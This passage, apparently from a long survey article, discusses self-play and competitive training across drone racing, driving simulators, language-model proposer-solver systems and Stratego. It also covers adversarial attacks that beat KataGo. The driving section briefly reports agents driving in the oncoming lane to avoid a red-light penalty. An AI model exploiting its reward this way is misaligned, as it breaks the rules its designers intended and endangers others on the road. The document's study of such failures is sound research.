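Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other extinct, or may reach an optimum that prevents the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a local optimum where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees seem to have done. The race may also cycle continuously.

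Neither team can go extinct in hide-and-seek, because the training system keeps supplying both however badly one does. The sixth phase could be an optimum for the hiders, if seekers have no counter to a room in which everything is locked. It could also be a local optimum, if a counter exists but the seekers are unlikely to find it. A long period without a new strategy is not strong evidence against a local optimum, since about 270 million games passed between the defense against ramps and the first box surfing.

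In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) agree that arms races help learners by matching them with opponents of similar ability, but doubt that arms races alone can keep producing new behavior. In two-player zero-sum games, the range of strategies narrows among the strongest players, as in the spinning-top study, and those players' experience stops changing. The researchers expect continued innovation to require games with more players or with partly shared interests.

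### Racing drones

Several recent projects have applied self-play to physical tasks, where agents must learn motor skills as well as strategy. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones to race through gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for abrupt maneuvers. Unlike most earlier systems, theirs gave no reward for getting closer to the next gate.

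The key comparison was with a drone that had the same rewards but trained without an opponent. It never completed a three-lap run on a difficult track with obstacles. Drones rewarded for progress toward the next gate also failed on both tracks with obstacles, because going around an obstacle meant temporarily moving away from the gate. The drones trained in competition won 91 percent of their simulated races on average. They also adapted to the opponent, reaching 9.9 meters per second while it was still flying but only 8.7 after it had crashed. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the other drone into the gate's frame.

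During training, the two drones took turns earning more reward. This could reflect either an arms race or a cycle, and Pasumarti and colleagues did not test which. They found that the drones had adapted to particular kinds of opponent. In three real races against a drone that flew poorly, the competitively trained drone crashed every time, twice when it had a clear lead.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measured this problem on a larger scale. Four drones that trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking complementary routes. When copies of one of them raced each other, they completed about 60 percent of the race on average. Drones trained in a league with varied opponents completed about 90 percent. In 64,000 simulated races among different kinds of drone, the league-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds a lap. Drones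 trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds but crashed in most of their races.

The league-trained policy also flew a real drone in five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. It finished every race, while Schaepper completed 53 percent of the distance on average, often crashing as he tried to catch up. The conditions were not quite equal, because a motion-capture system gave the AI the position of every drone, while Schaepper flew by onboard video.

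Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports a similar result for soccer with humanoid robots. The company gave its model one objective, to score, and had it play recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years. The model learned to get up after a fall, dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and the company then transferred it to a real robot. The post gives no scores or comparisons, so it is hard to tell how well the robot plays or how much self-play contributed.

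### Learning to drive among other learners

Driving differs from these contests because everyone loses in a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play have been in zero-sum games, while driving is probably not zero-sum. A driver's best policy still depends on what other drivers do.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. It covered 1.6 billion kilometers without any data from human drivers. The agents earned rewards for reaching their destinations and paid penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The weights on these rewards varied from agent to agent, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. One test blocked all but one lane of a highway:

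| simulated steps of training | behavior at the blockage |
|---|---|
| **100 million** | cars leave their lanes and crash |
| **1 billion** | cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| **5 billion** | merging appears, but cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| **10 billion** | cars in the leftmost lane sometimes succeed |
| **100 billion** | all cars get through without incident |

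As in hide-and-seek, new skills appeared without any change to the reward design. But the sequence looks more like gradual improvement than a series of counterstrategies, because merging gets easier when other drivers are good at it. The trained policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one that uses recorded traffic.

Agents that learn only from one another may settle on rules that nobody else follows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a similar but much smaller system on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters in which a car approaching from a side road should have given way to a car on the main road. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome only once. The agents had learned to negotiate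 junctions, apparently without using the legal rule, which their reward did not include.

This works less well with other kinds of driver. In a test with cars controlled by hand-written rules, the trained car sometimes tried to overtake when another car was coming the other way, and both braked and stayed stopped. The agents also sometimes drove in the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty for running a red light, which applied only to the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues' system scored far below Gigaflow on the benchmarks. One version had trained on 57 years of simulated driving and another on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. More training might remove some of these faults, but it would not by itself make the agents follow a convention that has no effect on their reward.

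*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play. The agents earn a simple reward for reaching their goals safely, and training also pulls them toward the human examples, much as AlphaStar's training did. The trained agents coordinated with recorded human drivers they had not seen in training.

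### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model playing both roles, one hider against one seeker. The model saw only camera images and acted through short Python programs. Its weights did not change, but after every five games each agent reviewed its own play and wrote down lessons for the next round, without access to the other's private observations. The hiders were building shelters by round 4, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10.

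That is about 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million in 2019, but *AgentGarten* cautions against treating the ratio as a measure of relative efficiency. The earlier agents had to learn from scratch how objects move, whereas the new ones already knew what walls and ramps are for. The new agents may also have read about the 2019 experiment in their training data. If so, they needed practice in carrying out the strategies but did not need competition to discover them.

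## Self-play in language models

The model in *AgentGarten* learned by writing notes while its weights stayed fixed. Since 2025, other projects have used self-play to update the weights of language models, usually to make them better at mathematics, programming and general reasoning. In one design, a model plays zero-sum games against itself, and in the other, a proposer writes problems for a solver.

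### Playing zero-sum games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation over resources. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model plays both sides of many games, with an instruction telling it which side it is on. It writes out its reasoning before each move.
2. At the end of a game, the winner's side receives 1 and the loser's −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
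3. The training program subtracts the recent average result for that side of that game.
4. It makes the text that led to above-average results more likely, and the rest less likely.

The third step corrects for unequal sides by subtracting each player's average reward. If the first player averages 0.4, that player's win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, while the second player's win counts as 1.4. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

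Training with 400 steps of self-play on three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight reasoning benchmarks. The model scored 43.4 percent when trained on Kuhn poker alone, so the other two games added little. It scored 39.7 percent when trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points from self-play.

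The self-play model won 51 to 52 percent of its games against its version from 16 training steps earlier. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent. Liu and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that self-play kept the model learning, but a win rate near 50 percent is normal in self-play and doesn't show progress. The outside benchmarks are better evidence, and the model trained against the fixed opponent gained less on them.

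*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 29 families of games, 26 of them new. One language model wrote the rules of each game and another turned them into code, inside templates that fixed how the game gave out rewards. A third model wrote its own code from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that a model eight times its size had played against itself raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Its own self-play then raised the average to 64.9, so imitation accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained. The games added little to the gain from imitation, since imitating the same larger model on other reasoning tasks raised the average to 60.8.

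### Writing problems for a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose programming problems and to solve them, without any problems written by people. One round has four steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, such as a short Python program with an input.
2. A code executor runs the program. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer.
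3. As solver, the model tries several times to predict the output. In other tasks it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples.
4. The executor checks the answers. The solver earns a reward for each correct one, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model in turn. One copy, the proposer, writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, which a code executor cannot check. The other, the solver, answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct.

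### The proposer's reward

Let p be the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. The main systems pay the proposer as follows:

- Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if every attempt fails
- R-Zero: 1 − 2|p − ½|
- Language Self-Play: −p, if the solver earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure
- SPADE: p_h − p, where p_h is the success rate when the solver receives a hint

According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), R-Zero's formula uses the share of answers that match the most common one, because the true success rate is unknown.

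Suppose the proposer asks how many ways there are to cover a 2 by 10 strip with dominoes, and half of the solver's answers are 89, which is correct. R-Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1, the maximum. The solver then trains on this and similar questions until 95 percent of its answers are 89. The reward for the same question is now 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. R-Zero also discards questions on which agreement is outside 30 to 80 percent, so the solver no longer trains on this one. Under Absolute Zero's formula, the reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

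A question at 50 percent is useful because R-Zero and several similar systems train the solver by comparing each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same question. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average and the solver learns nothing. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1 percent of the time when p is 50 percent, but 66 percent of the time when p is 95 percent. Evenly matched opponents are useful in games for the same reason.

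The formulas reward hard problems differently. If the solver succeeds once in ten attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.2 in R-Zero but 0.9 in Absolute Zero. Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favoring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the proposer tries to minimize the solver's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. On its own, this rule would give the highest reward for impossible questions.

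SPADE (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding such questions. Its proposer writes whole environments in code, such as a puzzle that takes many moves, and a hint for each. The proposer's reward is the amount by which the hint raises the solver's success rate. An impossible task earns nothing because the hint doesn't help, and a task that the solver completes 95 percent of the time without the hint can earn at most 0.05. But this formula alone would also reward a game of guessing a random number if the hint revealed the number, even though the solver could learn nothing from the game.

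In all four systems, a problem's value depends on the current solver. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, uses this to push the proposer toward harder questions as the solver improves. The effect resembles negative frequency-dependent selection with a delay. The more often the proposer writes one type of problem, the sooner the solver masters it and its value falls. If the solver later forgets that type, its value rises again, so cycles are possible.

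### Gains and how long they last

| | base model | source of the solver's reward | result on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPIRAL** | Qwen3-4B-Base | rules of three games | 34.0 to 44.5 |
| **GameSmith, self-play stage** | Qwen3-4B-Base after imitation | rules of many games | 62.5 to 64.9 |
| **Absolute Zero** | general and coding versions of Qwen 7B | code executor | up 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics |
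| **R-Zero** | Qwen3-4B-Base | agreement among the solver's own answers | 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics, at its best |
| **SPADE** | a model with 30 billion parameters | code that the proposer writes | 5.3 points above the best fixed set of environments |

These gains are hard to compare because the papers use different tests and score even the same test differently. Before any self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 29.4 percent on the Minerva benchmark in *SPIRAL*, 38.2 in one later paper and 51.8 in another. Both later papers report an average of 49.1 in mathematics for R-Zero, but they report 42.6 and 46.2 for the base model, so R-Zero's gain is 6.5 points in one paper and 2.9 in the other.

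A score from the end of a run, such as SPIRAL's after 400 steps, also doesn't show whether the gain would survive further training. R-Zero has been followed for the longest. Huang, Yu and colleagues reported that after three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model had also gained 3.8 points in general reasoning. Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued for two more rounds in *R-Diverse*. The smaller model peaked in the third round and had fallen back to 42.9, near its starting point, by the fifth, while the larger one kept most of its gain in mathematics. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the smaller model for ten rounds and found that it ended 11.6 points below the untrained model.

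### Problem types that return

R-Zero penalizes each question in proportion to the share of similar questions in the current batch, which gives rare types an advantage. Li, He and colleagues found that this rule ignores questions from earlier rounds. They also found that it judges similarity by wording, so it counts a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from the same puzzle about cars and bicycles.

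The penalty fell during training even as the questions became more repetitive. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share judged to repeat an earlier question rose from 71 to 84 percent. They call this cycling, but a proposer that kept generating the same types of question throughout would produce the same figures.

*Questioning the Questions* suggests that the range of questions narrows. By the fifth round, three types made up 59.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions. R-Zero's measure of similarity had split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 30 percent of a batch, each of its questions should receive a penalty of 0.3, but splitting the type into 22 equal groups reduces that penalty to about 0.014.

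R-Diverse adds a memory of earlier questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them. It compares questions by translating each into a short program that would solve it, which removes most differences in wording. The solver also practices on old questions, much as game-playing agents train against past versions of their opponents. With these changes, the smaller model's mathematics score rose in every round and reached 52.6 in the fifth. Removing the memory lowered the final score by 3 points.

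Li, He and colleagues also ran something close to a tournament between saved versions. They took 200 questions from each round's proposer and gave them to the solvers from every round:

| questions from | untrained solver | solver after round 1 | after round 3 | after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **round 1** | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| **round 3** | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| **round 5** | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

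The last solver did best on old questions as well as new ones, and later questions were harder for every solver. In a cycle, solvers would have lost skill on earlier questions. With 200 questions per set, differences of a few points could be luck, but the pattern suggests that R-Diverse did not cycle during these five rounds.

R-Quest, the system in *Questioning the Questions*, explicitly favors rare question types. It compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and gives no reward for difficulty if any of them is of the same type. The chance of having no match is about 43 percent (0.9⁸) for a question whose type makes up 10 percent of the batch, and about 6 percent for one whose type makes up 30 percent.

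### Collapse and the filter on training data

Many proposed questions have no correct answer, for example because they leave out a condition. In R-Zero, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Of the questions that R-Zero kept for training, only 27.6 percent were valid. This is probably because the solver gives different answers to an ambiguous question, which makes it look like a good question of medium difficulty.

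To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained two solvers on the same set of 1,273 questions, except that for one solver a stronger model had repaired the 507 invalid ones. That solver finished with a score of 49.9 in mathematics, compared with 46.5 for the other.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the effect of the filter from that of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their outputs. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. They repeated the experiment in a miniature language whose programs always give one definite integer. The solver's final accuracy was:

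| solver's reward | filter | Python | miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true output** | on | 71% | 61% |
| **agreement** | on | 67% | 60–63% |
| **true output** | off | under 1% | 50–58% |
| **agreement** | off | under 1% | 18–38% |
| **before training** | | 14% | 53% |

Training with the filter succeeded under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. In Python, no reward prevented collapse without the filter. The proposer wrote programs whose outputs depended on chance or on how the computer displayed numbers, so the solver learned little even from the true output. In the miniature language, where such programs are impossible, a reward based on the true output kept accuracy near its starting level without a filter.

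In these experiments, a reward based on something outside the model was therefore neither necessary nor always sufficient. But the filter is an outside check, because it runs each program. R-Zero filters its questions by how consistently the solver answers them, and its filter made the data worse.

When there was no filter and the solver was rewarded for agreement, checking the proposer's claims against true outputs did not help either. Collapse came faster, apparently because the proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer.

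Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5 percent of the programs it should have rejected, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its accuracy in training, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent with a 20 percent leak, but 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled after about 440 steps, by which time less than 1 percent of new proposals were entering the training data.

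Before self-play begins, R-Quest trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. The solver's score was still highest in the tenth round, 5.75 points above the untrained model's. This is the longest-lasting gain among the R-Zero variants described here, but it depends on a stronger model's labels.

### Populations of proposers and solvers

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) replaced Absolute Zero's single model with four proposers and four solvers. Each is a small set of trainable weights added to the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The system pairs proposers with solvers of similar strength, using a form of the prioritized sampling from AlphaStar's league. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies of the best members or combinations of two of them. Unlike most of the methods described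 so far, it includes inheritance, mutation and recombination as well as selection.

When one model played both roles, it settled on problems it could easily solve. By step 100, some of its programs did nothing but multiply a number by three. The population's proposers wrote increasingly complex and varied programs. Its average benchmark scores were also higher, but so were those of a single separate pair:

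| | training steps | average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| **untrained model** | 0 | 38.8 |
| **one model in both roles** | 200 | 42.3 |
| **one proposer and one solver** | 200 | 44.9 and 45.4 |
| **four of each** | 200 | 44.9 and 45.5 |
| **eight of each** | 100 | 42.6 and 42.5 |

Each row gives two averages, one for proposers and one for solvers. Separating the roles helped, but the larger population added almost nothing to the overall average. It scored about 27 percent on one set of recent programming problems, compared with 17 percent for the single pair, but did slightly worse in mathematics. The run with eight proposers and eight solvers had only half as much training, so it can't show whether a still larger population would help.

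The advantage alternated between the proposers and the solvers, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret as an arms race. The variety of programs also grew, which makes a cycle less likely.

### What stays fixed and what moves

In SPIRAL and GameSmith, the rules and the criterion for winning stay fixed while the opponent changes. In Absolute Zero and PopuLoRA, the executor applies a fixed standard for correct answers, but the proposer's reward changes because it depends on how well the current solver does.

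Other systems keep less fixed. SPADE's proposer writes the code that determines whether the solver has succeeded, so only the Python language, the checks on whether an environment runs, and a collection of documents the proposer draws on remain fixed. In R-Zero, the questions, their difficulty and the answers that count as correct all change as the two models change. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

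A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. The researchers behind one theorem-proving system discussed in *SPADE* therefore added a frozen model to score the proposer's conjectures and limit collapse. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank such checks, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's judgment of its own work at the bottom. They surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems with stronger checks have shown stronger self-improvement.

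### Use by leading laboratories

The studies in this section used open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and do not establish whether leading laboratories train their main language models through self-play. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders know only what the laboratories choose to publish about their practice. According to *SPADE*, major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. That shows demand for tasks with checkable results, but laboratories can use such environments without self-play.

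## In what sense training against opponents has a fixed target

Whether training against other learners optimizes one fixed target depends on what "target" means. It can mean any of these:

- a fixed reward rule: the same result of a game always earns the same score
- a fixed function of the parameters: each setting of an agent's weights has one value, whoever the opponents are, and training climbs that function
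- a fixed optimum: a best policy or mixture of policies that stays the same while the agents learn
- a rising quantity: a measure of strength that training keeps increasing, apart from random noise

Single-agent training has all of them, so there is little reason to tell them apart. With opponents, they separate:

| | fixed reward rule | fixed function that training climbs | fixed optimum | rising quantity |
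|---|---|---|---|---|
| **single-agent training** | yes | yes, J | yes, the policy with the highest J | J |
| **transitive self-play** | yes | yes, the rating f | yes, the highest-rated agent | f |
| **cyclic self-play** | yes | no | yes, the equilibrium, but training may circle it or move away | none |
| **league** | yes, for match results | only while the list of opponents stays the same | yes, the game's equilibrium | worst-case score of the best mixture of saved players, which can't fall |
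| **proposer and solver** | for the solver, if an outside program checks the answers | no | none known in general | scores on outside tests, in some runs and for a time |

The quantity that rises in a league measures the whole collection of players rather than any one player. When populations compete through their best mixtures, as in the experiments by Balduzzi and colleagues, adding a player can't lower a population's result, because the mixture can assign the newcomer zero weight. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection with only rock loses by 1 to the worst possible opponent. Adding paper allows a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses by at most a third on average. Adding scissors improves the worst case to a draw on average. Each addition improves the collection, although every player in it still loses by 1 to some opponent.

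### Exploitability as a fixed function

One can object that the table overlooks a fixed function that every two-player zero-sum game has. In the notation used for self-play, the exploitability of a policy v is

e(v) = max over w of φ(w, v)

This score does not depend on which other agents are training, and its minimum in a symmetric game is known to be zero. For most single-agent problems, nobody knows the best achievable value of the objective in advance.

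Such a function exists, as the objection says, but training need not steadily reduce it. The earlier learner, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an exploitability of 0.3, which is what paper earns against it. Under the replicator equation, the learner cycles around the equilibrium, and its exploitability falls to about 0.15 and rises back to 0.30 three times in each cycle. A researcher who measured it only at the start and at a low point would see it halved and wrongly conclude that training was steadily reducing it.

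Reducing exploitability would take a different update. Paper's winnings equal rock's share minus scissors' share, so the learner should move probability from rock to scissors. The replicator equation moves it to paper, 0.05 per unit of time from rock and 0.04 from scissors, so paper's winnings fall at a rate of only 0.01. To reduce e(v) directly, a learner would have to find the best response to its current policy, improve slightly against it, and repeat. In a large game, each small improvement could require a whole training run.

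The objection does hold for the learner's average policy, but the network at the end of training plays its current one.

Results between agents are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that agents for a card game were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to beat it. The figure is rough because the study trained only one such opponent per agent.

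### Making the current policy settle

Regularized methods change the learning rule so that the current policy approaches equilibrium. They compare the policy π with a reference policy μ and adjust each action's payoff u(a) to

u(a) − τ log(π(a)/μ(a))

where τ sets the strength of the adjustment. An action loses payoff if the learner plays it more often than the reference does, and gains payoff if the learner plays it less often.

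Suppose the reference is 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and τ is 0.2. The learner now spirals inward and settles at 0.326, 0.386, 0.288, where all three moves have the same adjusted payoff. To see why it settles, let π* be this resting point and measure the learner's distance from it by the divergence D(π*, π), the sum of π*(a) log(π*(a)/π(a)) over all actions. In a symmetric zero-sum game the original payoffs cancel out of the rate of change, leaving only the effect of the adjustment:

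dD/dt = −τ[D(π*, π) + D(π, π*)]

Both divergences are positive until the learner reaches π*, so the distance keeps falling until then. With τ = 0.2, it falls by at least 63 percent every five units of time. Without the adjustment, τ is zero and the distance stays constant, so the learner follows the closed orbit again.

The resting point is closer to equilibrium than the starting policy, but it isn't the equilibrium, because the reference pulls on it. One remedy is to make the resting point the new reference and start again:

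| | rock, paper, scissors | exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| **first reference** | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.30 |
| **after one round** | 0.326, 0.386, 0.288 | 0.06 |
| **after two rounds** | 0.315, 0.346, 0.338 | 0.03 |
| **after three rounds** | 0.330, 0.331, 0.339 | 0.01 |

With a smaller τ, each round would settle closer to equilibrium but take longer. The other remedy is to keep the same reference and gradually reduce τ.

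### DeepNash

DeepMind used the first remedy for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the program DeepNash, puts the size of the game tree at about 10^535 nodes. That is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response and minimize exploitability directly. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the same loop as the table, in which the program transforms the game using a reference policy, learns until play converges, and uses the result to update the transformation.

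DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who made a later program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that this overstated its strength, because most players had already left the site and those who remained were far from the top level. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and return to it. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

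### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, uses the second remedy. Training pulls its play toward a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. This pull is strong at first and weakens during training. A separate network learns to arrange the pieces, and its bonus for varied arrangements also shrinks.

The size of the learning steps has to shrink along with the pull. In rock-paper-scissors, finite steps push the learner outward, as an earlier section showed, and the adjustment has to outweigh that push. Near equilibrium, with equal reference probabilities, a learner that adds η times the adjusted payoffs to its logits converges only if

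η < 2τ/(τ² + 1/3)

The limit is about 1.07 for τ = 0.2 and 0.12 for τ = 0.02. A learner that weakened the adjustment without taking smaller steps would start to spiral outward again. In practice, Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the regularization too slowly left the program underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly but lost the randomness in its play, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

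During a match, Ataraxos also searches. One network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves from many such guesses, using its own policy for both sides. It then makes one more learning update for that decision. Search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without a penalty for moving away from the trained policy, search lowered the rating to 1,733, because it found moves that worked only against the program's own policy.

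Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in 20 games over three weeks. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published the work on September 30, 2026.

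| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **training games** | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| **estimated cost of training** | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| **demonstration at a world championship** | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took.

The series gave Niemeijer, a strong opponent, time and money to find a weakness, and he found none that he could use repeatedly. But the series is weak evidence about exploitability in the strict sense. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, Niemeijer's average was −0.7, whereas an opponent who copied Ataraxos would average about zero. An opponent trained to exploit Ataraxos might do much better than either.

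Strong play doesn't always require such careful regularization. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information using plain policy-gradient self-play, rewarding only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters, so some smoothing still helped. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms grounded in game theory would clearly outperform policy gradients in such games.

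### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play. The training used less than 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

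Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones. The adversary, KataGo and an amateur therefore form a strategy cycle, even though KataGo is far above the skill level at which the spinning-top study suggests there would be many cycles.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97 percent win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability at those settings is at least 0.94. A beginner's is close to 1, which is almost the same, although KataGo is the best public Go program and would win practically every game between them. Exploitability may therefore barely change while self-play takes a network from random moves to superhuman strength. It is a fixed function of the policy, but it doesn't measure most of the improvement from such training.

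KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions based on the attack. The original adversary then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further and brought its win rate from zero back up to 92 percent. They also tried a defense of their own, with nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat the attacker. Fresh attackers got through both defenses:

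| defender | positions examined per move | attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker** | 512 | 81% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move. Training the attacker in the last row took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender.

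The nine rounds also show a limit of tournaments between saved versions. With enough search, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers could beat earlier defenders too. Later versions therefore tended to beat earlier ones, with no sign of a cycle, yet a separately trained attacker could still exploit the final defender easily. The tournament didn't reveal this weakness because it only tested whether agents could still beat opponents they had already met.

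As a third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but the same class of attack beat it too. They suspect self-play itself is responsible, because an agent whose only opponent judges positions the same way has little reason to explore positions that both misjudge. AlphaStar trained in a league with many different opponents, and human players still found gaps in its play.

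*ResTNet* (2024) combines two types of network and substantially reduced an existing attacker's success rate from about 70 percent. However, existing attackers are easier to stop than new ones, and KataGo's first defense also stopped the original attacker. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves.

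### When equilibria differ in value

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player who uses any equilibrium strategy can expect at least their equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. Exploitability is a sensible target only because of these two facts, and both can fail in other games.

Safety can already fail with three players. Suppose each player picks heads or tails. If all three match, everyone scores zero. Otherwise the odd one out loses 2 and the others gain 1 each. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would lose 2. But a player who always plays heads loses 2 in every game if the other two play tails. Randomizing evenly limits the worst average loss to 1, and no strategy guarantees better, so no player can guarantee the equilibrium score of zero.

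When players share some interests, equilibria can also differ in value. Suppose two agents each choose between a joint project and solo work. The project pays each of them 4 if both choose it and nothing to one who tries it alone, while solo work always pays 3. Both choosing the project is an equilibrium, and so is both working alone. Neither agent could gain by deviating from either equilibrium, so a measure of possible gains from deviation gives both the best possible score, zero, even though the first pays each agent 4 and the second pays 3.

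Learning may well lead to the worse outcome. The project is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it more than three quarters of the time, so two learners that start by choosing at random will both drift toward solo work. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the equilibrium that is safer when the partner's choice is uncertain, rather than the one with the higher payoff. Impossibility results also show that when learners don't know one another's payoffs, no rule for adjusting their play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

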